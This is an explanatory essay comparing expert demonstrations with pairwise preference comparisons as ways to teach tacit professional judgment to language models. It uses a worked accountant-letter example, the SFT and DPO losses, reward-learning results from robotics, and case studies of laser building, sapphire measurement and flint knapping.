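# Can demonstrations transmit tacit judgment that comparative feedback misses?

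## Demonstrations, comparisons and tacit judgment

Experts teach the standards of their work partly by demonstrating it and partly by judging what learners produce. Suppose a junior accountant has drafted a reply to a client who missed a tax deadline. The senior partner can rewrite the letter, or the junior can bring two drafts and the partner can say which is better. Developers now use both methods to train language models, the programs behind AI assistants. The dispute is over whether the rewritten letter conveys something about the unwritten standards of accountancy that no number of comparisons could, or whether comparisons would convey it too, only more slowly.

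Suppose the junior's draft opened with an apology, explained the penalty rules and ended with the amount due. The partner's version opens with the amount and the date, moves the rules to an attachment, offers a phone call and drops the apology, which a client's lawyer could read as an admission of fault. The junior can now compare a letter that meets the standard with one that did not, but isn't told the reasons for the changes. The partner may have offered a call because any accountant would offer one to a client facing a penalty, because this client dislikes letters, or because the partner prefers the telephone.

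The partner could instead choose between a draft with the apology and one without. If the drafts are otherwise identical, the junior learns about apologies more clearly than from a rewrite that changed four things at once. If they differ in ten ways, the junior learns little. If neither draft offers a phone call, the choice gives the junior no reason to consider one.

The rewrite is a demonstration, which is a response or performance that an expert produces to show how a task should be done. The choice is a comparison, or pairwise preference, which is a judgment that one of two given responses is better. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a framework, developed for robots, that treats all human feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the learner can see both options, whereas in a demonstration the options are everything the expert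 might have done. The learner gains a lot from the expert's search of that whole set, but has to guess what was in it. A junior who does not know that the firm forbids discussing penalties by email will misread why an email leaves them out. The framework also shows that the two signals are closely related. A learner can treat a rewrite as a comparison in which the new letter beats the old one, and Jeon and colleagues suggest interpreting improvements this way.

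### What the expert cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist pays attention to riding, not to the many small muscular acts it depends on, and knows how to perform those acts but cannot list them. A teacher can only point at instances of such knowledge, and a pupil who grasps what they have in common has discovered something the teacher could not say. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi says that apprentices, by watching and copying, pick up rules of the art that even the master does not explicitly know.

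That passage is close to the best argument for demonstrations, but Polanyi's own examples don't all favour them. Some are performances, like cycling and swimming. Others are acts of recognition, as when a physician names a disease at the bedside, a taxonomist places an insect, or anyone picks out a familiar face. People can express recognition as a verdict, without performing anything. A partner who cannot say why one letter is better can still choose it, so comparisons draw on tacit knowledge too. But comparisons depend on what the expert is shown. In another of Polanyi's examples, the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

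Polanyi's phrase leaves it open, as *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out, whether the knower cannot tell at the moment or cannot tell ever. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge by the reason it stays untold:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins, who came to the subject through a study of scientists learning to build a laser, counts much of what they knew under this head.
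- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, as balance on a bicycle does. Science could in principle describe it.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and nobody can at present foresee how to put it into words. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the judgment of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal rests on what the community accepts.

Collins adds that the three usually occur together and feel alike to the person trying to acquire them.

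A written response can easily convey relational knowledge. The partner never thought to mention that clients want the figure first, but puts it first when writing the letter. A letter conveys very little somatic knowledge, which matters much less for accountants than for surgeons. Collective knowledge is the difficult case because one letter shows only one application of a norm, while a member of the profession also knows when to depart from it.

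Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of how little tacit judgment may be written down. Gravitational-wave physicists looked at a paper from the fringe of their field. One called it professionally done, with clear figures, but they chose not to study it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and something in the style seemed off. Collins and Thorne argue that such judgment develops mostly through talk within closed groups of experts, which is missing from the written text that models are trained on. But Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, also holds that thorough immersion in a group's language can substitute for practice, so that members cannot tell the outsider from one of their own. If so, a large body of expert writing might convey much that a single letter does not.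 The physicists' refusal was also a verdict, and a record of it would capture the result of their tacit judgment without its grounds. The argument from private talk is therefore a problem for written demonstrations, but it does not put comparisons at an obvious disadvantage.

### How a model learns from each signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of demonstrated responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

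$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the expert's reply and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs. $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those numbers would produce exactly that reply. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the collection. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is one and falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so the minus sign makes the loss large wherever the model assigns the expert's reply a low probability. The formula doesn't mark which words of the letter mattered, so it treats the offer of a phone call and the choice of "Kind regards" the same way.

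Learning from comparisons takes an extra assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the better-scoring response wins more often the wider the gap:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ when both answer the same request, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. The reward function, $r$, gives each response its score. Equal scores mean an even chance. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance of being preferred when the gap is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Adding ten points to both letters' scores changes no predicted choice, because only the gap matters. Under this model, comparisons therefore show which letter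 is better, but not whether either was fit to send. This matters less than it may seem, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that reward functions differing only by a constant for each request lead to the same best model.

The older way of using comparisons first fits a reward function to them and then trains the model to earn high reward without straying far from the reference model, the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues merged the two steps into direct preference optimization (DPO). The best possible result of the older procedure has a known form: it is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. They turned this around to express the reward through the model. The reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much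 likelier the trained model makes a response than the reference model did, plus a term that is the same for every response to the request. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_w - g_l)}\right)\right], \qquad g_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

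In this formula, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over the comparisons. $g_w$ measures how much more likely the chosen response is under the trained model than under the reference model, and $g_l$ measures the same for the rejected response. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference. The loss falls as $g_w$ increases relative to $g_l$, so training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

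Pan and colleagues prove that if a good response appears in none of the pairs, a step of DPO training does not change its probability. Strictly, this result describes a model that stores each response separately. A real network shares parameters across responses, so the probability of a missing response does drift during training, but the loss has no term for whether it rises or falls.

Developers usually use demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for DPO, but they don't have to. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward from demonstrations alone by training a small classifier to distinguish the experts' answers from the model's own. If a model fails to learn a norm through SFT on a set of expert letters, the letters may still contain it.

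### What rubrics leave out

People who argue for demonstrations often begin from the failure of checklists. This confuses two contrasts, one between comparisons and demonstrations, and another between both of these and articulated criteria (standards put into words, such as a rubric). An example from Polanyi shows the difference. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and the result served only as one clue among others. Yet a witness who fails to recognize a face from a photograph may pick the person out at an identification parade, choosing among the options on view without anyone describing the face.

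Recent work on language models has the same shape. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found that giving models the experts' explicit criteria and reasoning did not always bring the models' judgments closer to the experts'. That is evidence against relying on rubrics, and it leaves comparisons untouched. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, go further, because their models trained directly on texts and human verdicts picked up preferences that their rubrics had left out. The verdicts were votes, acceptances and prizes, all of them judgments on work that somebody else had written. So in that study the part missing from the rubrics did reach the learner through judgments, with no expert writing a model answer. (Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this part is tacit knowledge, only that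 several other explanations fail.)

### Four tests and two claims

Whether demonstrations carried something that comparisons could not is really four questions, and a study can answer one of them while leaving the rest open:

1. Is the norm in the signal?
2. Could the other signal have held it?
3. Did the learner extract it?
4. What did it cost?

A professional norm is a standard that practitioners hold each other to, and a single expert's letter mixes such norms with that expert's habits. Lin and colleagues stress that experts differ from one another and change their own judgments over time. One partner's letter may reflect a personal fondness for the telephone, and it takes letters from several partners to find that out. Comparing the junior's two drafts could not reveal the phone call because neither draft included it, but a third draft could have. It is much easier to show that a particular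 set of comparisons lacked a norm than to show that any set would have.

Extraction needs its own evidence, because training can look successful when it has failed. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected letter a hundred times as likely as the chosen one, and DPO narrows this to ten times. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to about 0.10, close to its minimum of zero, even though the model still favours the worse letter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO can get stuck favouring the rejected response if the reference model favours it strongly enough, because the gradient weakens during training. The older two-step procedure can also end up favouring the rejected letter, because it too penalises distance from the reference. SFT has a similar weakness. A model that offers every client a phone call has copied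 the letter and may have missed the norm. In both cases, the evidence has to come from new requests, preferably ones where the right response looks different.

Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but this compares them item by item. If a rewrite takes the partner twenty minutes and a choice takes two, the useful comparison is between what one rewrite teaches and what ten choices teach.

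The strong claim for demonstrations is that comparisons cannot convey some professional norms, no matter how many comparisons the expert makes or how well someone chooses the pairs. The weak claim is that comparisons can convey them, but less efficiently. A theorem in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) counts against the strong claim, at least for norms that are visible in the finished response. It shows that with enough comparisons, covering every possible response, preference optimization amounts to fitting the whole distribution of responses that the preferences imply. Nobody can collect comparisons over every possible letter, so a defender of the strong claim can argue that the letters learners actually produce all leave out the phone call. But if a person, or a model varying its drafts at random, produces even one letter that includes the call, the partner can pick it out.

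Who wrote the better letter then matters a lot. If the partner's own rewrite is the chosen response in the pair, the comparison contains a complete demonstration, so a model's learning the norm from that pair doesn't show that choosing alone would have been enough.

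## What each signal can reveal: a worked example

Suppose the partner's letter to the client has ten features, each either present or absent, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible letters. Professional norms fix three of the features: the letter must open with the amount due, offer a phone call and not apologise. The other seven are matters of taste, such as whether to use the client's first name, and the partner decides each by tossing a coin. The more of the three requirements a letter meets, the better it is. The junior knows that exactly three features matter, but not which three or whether each should be present or absent.

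One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A demonstration picks out one letter from 1,024, which takes ten bits, but seven of those bits are coin tosses, from which the junior learns nothing about accountancy. The junior starts with 960 possible norms, because there are 120 ways to choose three features out of ten and eight ways to set them. After one letter, any of the 120 trios could still be the right one, but only with the settings that appear in the letter. The demonstration has cut the possibilities from 960 to 120, a factor of eight, which is three bits.

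A choice between two letters can at best cut the possibilities in half, so it gives at most one bit. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) makes this point for robots. A choice usually gives less. If the partner picks the better letter only 73% of the time, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts for a score gap of 1, the choice gives about 0.16 bits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters for whom examining the evidence takes effort. When such a rater processes none of the relevant evidence, the choice carries no information about which response is better, even though it looks like any other choice.

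### Telling norms from tastes

One letter doesn't show which three features matter. With more letters, the junior can look for features that never change. A taste, which the partner decides by coin toss, stays the same across four letters with probability 1/8, so on average about one of the seven tastes (0.875) will still look like a norm.

| Letters seen | Tastes that still look like norms (average) | Bits added by the latest letter (average) |
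|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

By the fifth letter, a demonstration adds less than a well-chosen comparison can. The simplest such comparison is between two letters that differ in one feature. If the partner prefers one of them, the feature is part of the norm, and if the partner sees no difference, it's a matter of taste. Ten of these comparisons identify the whole norm. At two minutes each, they take the partner twenty minutes, the same time as writing one letter, which would have left 120 possibilities open.

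This works only if the partner can answer "no difference". If the partner has to choose, the answer about a taste is another coin toss, and the junior must repeat each pair four times to reduce the error rate to the same one in eight, which takes forty choices compared with four letters. Bıyık and colleagues tested an "About Equal" option with simulated users and found that it consistently reduced wrong answers.

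Real experts follow habits in matters of taste rather than choosing at random. Suppose the partner has a habit for each of the seven matters of taste and follows it nine times in ten. After four letters, about 4.6 of the seven habits will, on average, look like norms. If the partner never varies the sign-off, it will look like a norm however many letters the junior reads. A comparison can show that it is only a habit, as long as the partner is willing to admit that another sign-off would do just as well.

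Bıyık and colleagues saw a related failure in a study with a real robot arm. Fifteen people taught the arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and fifteen comparisons. The researchers then tested it on new layouts, including one with the block closer to the arm. After training on demonstrations alone, the arm often did not even move towards the goal, and in several of these cases the learned reward function put too much weight on avoiding the block. Participants clearly preferred the results of the mixed training. However, people had to steer the arm from a keyboard and many did it badly, so the study does not cleanly compare the two signals.

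When pairs differ in many ways, one remedy is to ask for several verdicts instead of one. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better of two robot performances on each criterion separately. Across six tasks, this approach beat methods that used one overall verdict, or only a success signal, by 38 percentage points. But people must be able to name what they are judging, so it helps less with a norm that the expert can't put into words.

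### When the drafts never include the feature

Ten comparisons were enough because someone could switch each feature on and off. Developers often take pairs from the model's own drafts instead. Suppose the model offers a phone call in one reply out of 1,000. Two independent drafts then differ on the phone call with probability

$$2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.002$$

so the partner judges about 500 pairs, on average, for each one that could teach the model about phone calls. At two minutes each, that is nearly seventeen hours. Even that pair is a weak lesson. If the model sets the other nine features at random, the two drafts will differ on four or five of those as well, and the partner will choose the draft with the phone call only about 81% of the time.

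The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference optimization in similar terms, as mostly reweighting behaviour that the model can already produce. (The coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues is a formal version of the same point.)

Someone could add an offer to phone to a draft, but they would have to think of it first. In the example, a program could try the ten features one at a time, but nobody has such a list for real letters. A hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand can make $10^{400}$ different texts, and a random change to one of them will almost never produce an offer to phone. The partner's letter supplies the idea. I think this is the main thing the count of bits leaves out, because the count starts with "offers a phone call" already on the junior's list of things that might matter.

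### One formula, two menus

Jeon and colleagues' framework, which treats both signals as choices from a menu, also gives the probability of each choice. An expert facing a menu $\mathcal{C}$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the expert picks better options. (Jeon and colleagues write it as $\beta$, which is not the $\beta$ in DPO.) The expert chooses at random when $\lambda = 0$ and almost always picks the best option when $\lambda$ is large. The menu holds two letters for a comparison and all 1,024 for a demonstration. For a comparison with $\lambda = 1$, the formula is Bradley-Terry.

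If each letter now gets one point for every requirement it meets, the sum over 1,024 letters splits into ten factors, one for each feature. The partner then gets each required feature right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$, independently of the others. The partner has the same probability of choosing correctly between two letters that differ only in that feature. So in this model, one demonstration carries exactly the same information as ten forced choices, one per feature.

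The equivalence fails if the features interact, for example if a phone call makes up for a missing apology. It also fails if the partner is more reliable at one task than the other. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that, even with equal reliability for both signals, demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person was reliable and comparisons were more informative when the person was not. An unreliable person giving a demonstration has a huge number of options and often picks an uninformative one, whereas a program can select two options that make a comparison informative. In the letter example, a partner who gets a single requirement right 73% of the time will choose correctly 95% of the time between a letter that meets all three requirements and one that meets none.

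Robotics researchers have mostly concluded that a learner should get demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Jeon and colleagues simulated navigation on small grids and found that demonstrations taught the most early on, while comparisons were better for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions with five queries of each kind, but comparisons ruled out the most with unlimited data. Bıyık and colleagues found in simulations that one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. They proved that, under their model, collecting demonstrations first never yields less information than the reverse order, because the program can use them to choose better questions. But on the simulated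 robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations did worse than one.

The order matters less if the learner keeps using both signals throughout. The sum in the formula is impractical to compute when the menu is very large, so Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, treat each demonstration as better than whatever the learner currently produces. This turns the demonstration into a set of comparisons. In four simulated environments, their method beat training on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. Demonstrations alone worked best in two of the environments, and mixtures of feedback worked best in the other two.

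Most of this robotics work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to an obstacle. Bıyık and colleagues and Larian and colleagues both make this assumption, and their experiments measure how quickly a learner finds the weights. They don't test whether it can discover a feature that nobody listed. This limitation matters a great deal for tacit judgment because an unstated professional norm may be such a feature.

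### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions a learner could not tell apart even with infinite data. The paper assumes a fixed environment with finitely many situations and actions, all observable, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. It also assumes that the learner has a correct model of how the expert produces the data, including any mistakes.

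Writing one letter is a very simple task of this kind, with one request and one choice. For that case, their results come to this:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What the learner can work out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who never errs and uses every best letter | Which letters are best | How the other letters rank |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs as the formula predicts, with $\lambda$ known | The gap between any two scores | A constant added to every score |
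| Comparisons without errors | The order of all the letters | The sizes of the gaps |
| Comparisons with errors as the formula predicts, with $\lambda$ known | The gap between any two scores | A constant added to every score |

A partner's comparisons can reveal more when the partner sometimes makes mistakes. A partner who never errs reveals only which letter is better. If the partner errs more often on close calls, the error rate also reveals how close the letters were. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form and on the learner seeing the same pair judged many times.

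The table matters most for trade-offs between norms. A flawless partner's letters always meet all three requirements, so they never show whether it's worse to leave out the phone call or to apologise. Comparing two letters, each with one of these faults, shows which is worse. But even an error-free comparison doesn't show how much worse, and the learner sometimes needs to know that. For example, a change to the model might prevent a serious mistake in one letter but make two others slightly clumsier.

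Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only such better-or-worse judgments can always pick the best of the available models. In their illustration, one model avoids a critical medical error on one prompt and another does slightly better on two prompts, so the worse model wins two comparisons to one. They argue that Bradley-Terry doesn't solve this. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice frequencies look the same. They asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement, collecting judgments on over 25,000 pairs. Answering took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice, and a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. (The raters did not actually pay.)

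Flawless letters reveal even less about trade-offs than comparisons do, so none of this favours demonstrations. But a demonstration can reveal a trade-off if the situation forces the expert to give something up. If the client's lawyer will agree to a phone call only after an apology, the partner's letter shows which norm the partner gives up. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for robots. Even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, and feedback from a different environment can separate them. So a junior may learn more about trade-offs from one letter to an awkward client than from a hundred routine ones.

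For many purposes the ambiguity does no harm. If the learner only has to write the best letter in the same circumstances, it only needs to know which letters are best, and every row of the table shows that. But Skalse and colleagues note that the order of the outcomes is not enough when an action's outcome is uncertain, because the learner has to weigh a likely small fault against an unlikely large one.

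### Testing the strong claim

In the letter example, the strong claim is false. Even if the junior has only the 1,024 letters and no list of features, a knockout tournament finds one of the best letters in 1,023 comparisons, and a standard sorting method puts them all in order in at most 9,217. The partner could have written one of the best letters straight away. How much of an advantage demonstrations have therefore depends on what the learner already knows. Ten comparisons are enough if the junior has a list of features, but finding even one of the best letters without it takes about a thousand.

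The same reasoning applies to any norm that amounts to a ranking of responses the expert can see, if the expert judges consistently and the pairs include the responses that matter. Several kinds of norm don't fit this description.

Some norms are about how to do the work. Suppose a careful accountant checks the amount due against the tax office's own record before writing. A letter with the correct figure looks the same whether or not anyone checked, so the junior can't learn to check from the partner's choice between two such letters, or from a letter the partner wrote. The junior would have to watch the partner at work, or learn from the partner's comparison of two recordings of people working.

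Other norms apply across many letters. A firm may require its accountants to treat similar clients alike, and comparing two letters to one client cannot show whether they do. Comparisons can still reveal this norm if the partner compares two whole files of correspondence. A norm may also depend on something that the expert sees and the learner does not, which makes it harder to learn from either demonstrations or comparisons. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites work on the related case of comparisons based on only part of what happened.

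The best case for the strong claim is a norm that experts follow when they write but don't apply when they judge. Perhaps the partner always offers a phone call without thinking about it, and doesn't notice when a junior's draft leaves it out. Then no number of the partner's choices would reveal the norm, but every letter the partner wrote would follow it. The formula assumes this can't happen, because it uses the same reward function for both signals.

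The mismatch can also run the other way. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned from their demonstrations would pick up a driving style they would reject if asked to choose.

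## Watching experts at work: lasers, stone tools and surgery

A junior who notices that the partner's letter offers a phone call can offer one in the next letter. The main difficulty is noticing the offer, because anyone who can write can type the sentence. Physicists, toolmakers and surgeons have a harder time learning from experts. They can watch an expert for days without seeing which details matter, and they can fail to do what the expert did even when they know exactly what it was.

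### A laser nobody built from the papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got past about half that pressure. The machine was small, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) traced how the design reached Britain, and this study led him to the subject of tacit knowledge. He found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, interviewed their scientists, and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

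Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or scientists who moved there for a time. One visit was often not enough. People went home, built something that failed, and then phoned or went back. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

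Part of the explanation is secrecy, which has nothing to do with tacit judgment. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article always proves that the work succeeded but never gives enough detail for anyone else to repeat it. Others let visitors look round and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, which is an effective way to keep information from a visitor who doesn't know what to ask.

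But the experts also didn't know what mattered in their own machines. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. Another laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people in the field thought insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory spotted this only through past experience.

Experts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied the equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the work impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the mistake wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Watching the careful machining would have strengthened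 the mistake, because a precise electrode works too. Comparing a rough electrode with a precise one would have corrected it, just as the junior learns from the partner's "no difference" that a sign-off is only a habit.

The evidence comes from interviews, and nobody assigned some laboratories to read and others to visit, so it can't separate the effect of watching from that of asking questions or trying again. Collins concedes that the laser suited his argument unusually well. The study also doesn't show that writing could never have been enough. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and an American laboratory set out to follow it, though it began by phoning the authors about the tolerances. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions some of the conclusions Collins has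 drawn from particular examples.

### Pork fat and patience

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes another transfer in more detail, between two groups that exchanged visits. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

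In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of suspending it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to explain, Checkhov looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as the group had been led to expect. He came back with another piece in the summer of 1999. After 90 hours in the laboratory over one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. A sample grown in America gave a similar result, and a Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

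Because of the bad crystal, some of the failure in between may have had nothing to do with skill. But Collins watched part of the work and could say what the Glasgow group had changed. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov took half as long, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. They had hung the crystal on suspensions as long as those planned for a real detector, but Checkhov kept the thread as short as possible so that it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also brought fine Chinese silk to use instead of their steel piano wire. The group's leader told Collins that, most of all, they learned patience. They used to accept a figure after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov would carry on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts.

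Some of this was already in print. The Moscow team's book has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a sketch that isn't to scale. The book also mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It has no way of specifying how much fat. (Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear, and found by trial and error that only some people had the right kind of skin.)

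Collins calls the problem with the short thread mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has countless features that might matter, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones, so the expert doesn't think to mention the thread and the learner doesn't think to ask. The phone call in the partner's letter is the same kind of gap, and a demonstration closes it by showing the learner the missing feature. By contrast, everyone involved knew the grease was important, but nobody could state the right amount, so someone had to point to it. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge.

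An expert can point out what matters without demonstrating it. When one run gave a slightly low reading, the physicist in charge blamed the band of grease that the thread had left on the crystal, because the band looked a little thin. An expert could teach a learner to judge this by choosing the better of two crystals the learner had greased. The group's leader described Checkhov's help in much the same way. Checkhov would look at what the group was doing and suggest a small change, and the reading improved. Or Checkhov would warn that some other change would make it worse, and it did. The transfer that finally worked therefore included both demonstrations and a steady supply of comparative judgments about the learners' own apparatus, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

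The visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian result was real, which kept them going through months of failure. Collins thinks papers could convey some of this if they reported how many months and runs a result had taken. It was also possible to succeed without a visit from Moscow. In July 1999 an Australian group mentioned that it had independently reproduced the Russian results using tungsten wire.

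### Five minutes with a hammerstone

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, came closer to measuring what watching adds. They had 184 students at the University of St Andrews learn to knap flint, which means striking sharp flakes off a stone core with a hammerstone, as human ancestors were doing 2.5 million years ago. They assigned the students at random to five conditions, each of which allowed more contact than the one before:

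1. In reverse engineering, the pupil saw only the flakes that a tutor had made.
2. In imitation/emulation, the pupil also watched the tutor make them, but the two could not interact.
3. In basic teaching, the tutor could also slow down, turn to give the pupil a clear view, and adjust the pupil's grip.
4. In gestural teaching, they could use any gestures but make no vocal sounds.
5. In verbal teaching, they could talk.

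Every pupil had a core and a hammerstone to practise with. Pupils learned for five minutes, had up to twenty minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from a single core, and then taught the next pupil. Some chains had up to five people and others up to ten, and a trained experimenter taught the first person in each. The researchers weighed, measured and graded more than 6,000 pieces of flint. A flake counted as viable if someone could have cut with it, and the quality score combined its mass, its diameter and the length of its cutting edge.

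These are their estimates for the first pupil in a chain:

| Measure | Saw only flakes | Watched | Basic teaching | Gestures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality score | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Viable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were viable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Viable flakes per minute | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.37 |
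| Share of the core used | 44% | 46% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Chance that a hit produced a viable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Taken at face value, watching improved total quality about a quarter as much as verbal teaching did, and speed almost not at all by comparison. But the plausible range for total quality is 9.2 to 17.9 for pupils who saw only flakes and 11.1 to 21.4 for those who watched, so the real benefit could be nothing or fairly large. Morgan and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that watching helped at all.

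Before any lesson, the researchers gave every student, including those who would only watch, five minutes with flakes of varying quality, some leather and some wooden sticks, to find out what makes a flake good. They all therefore started with some ability to tell a good flake from a bad one, but that was not enough to make them good at producing one.

The pupils could watch the technique, but Morgan and colleagues suggest that the strike is too fast for an onlooker to see where the hammerstone lands or at what angle the core is tilted. If so, the demonstration contained the information and the pupils failed to extract it. A tutor can help by slowing down, turning the core and pointing. A tutor who can talk can also name the angle, which tells the pupil what to look for next time. Pupils did best when their tutors could talk, which weakens the case for treating craft as the prime example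 of knowledge that can't be put into words.

How the researchers paid demonstrators also matters. In the watching condition, part of their pay depended on how well they knapped while being watched, which discouraged teaching. In the teaching conditions, it depended on how well the pupil did afterwards. Mark Ho and colleagues studied this difference between performing and showing in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). They asked people to move across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people only had to score well, while others had to show an observer how the game worked. Those showing the game deliberately made it obvious which tiles were safe, and standard algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour learned better from their moves than from those of people who were only trying to score well.

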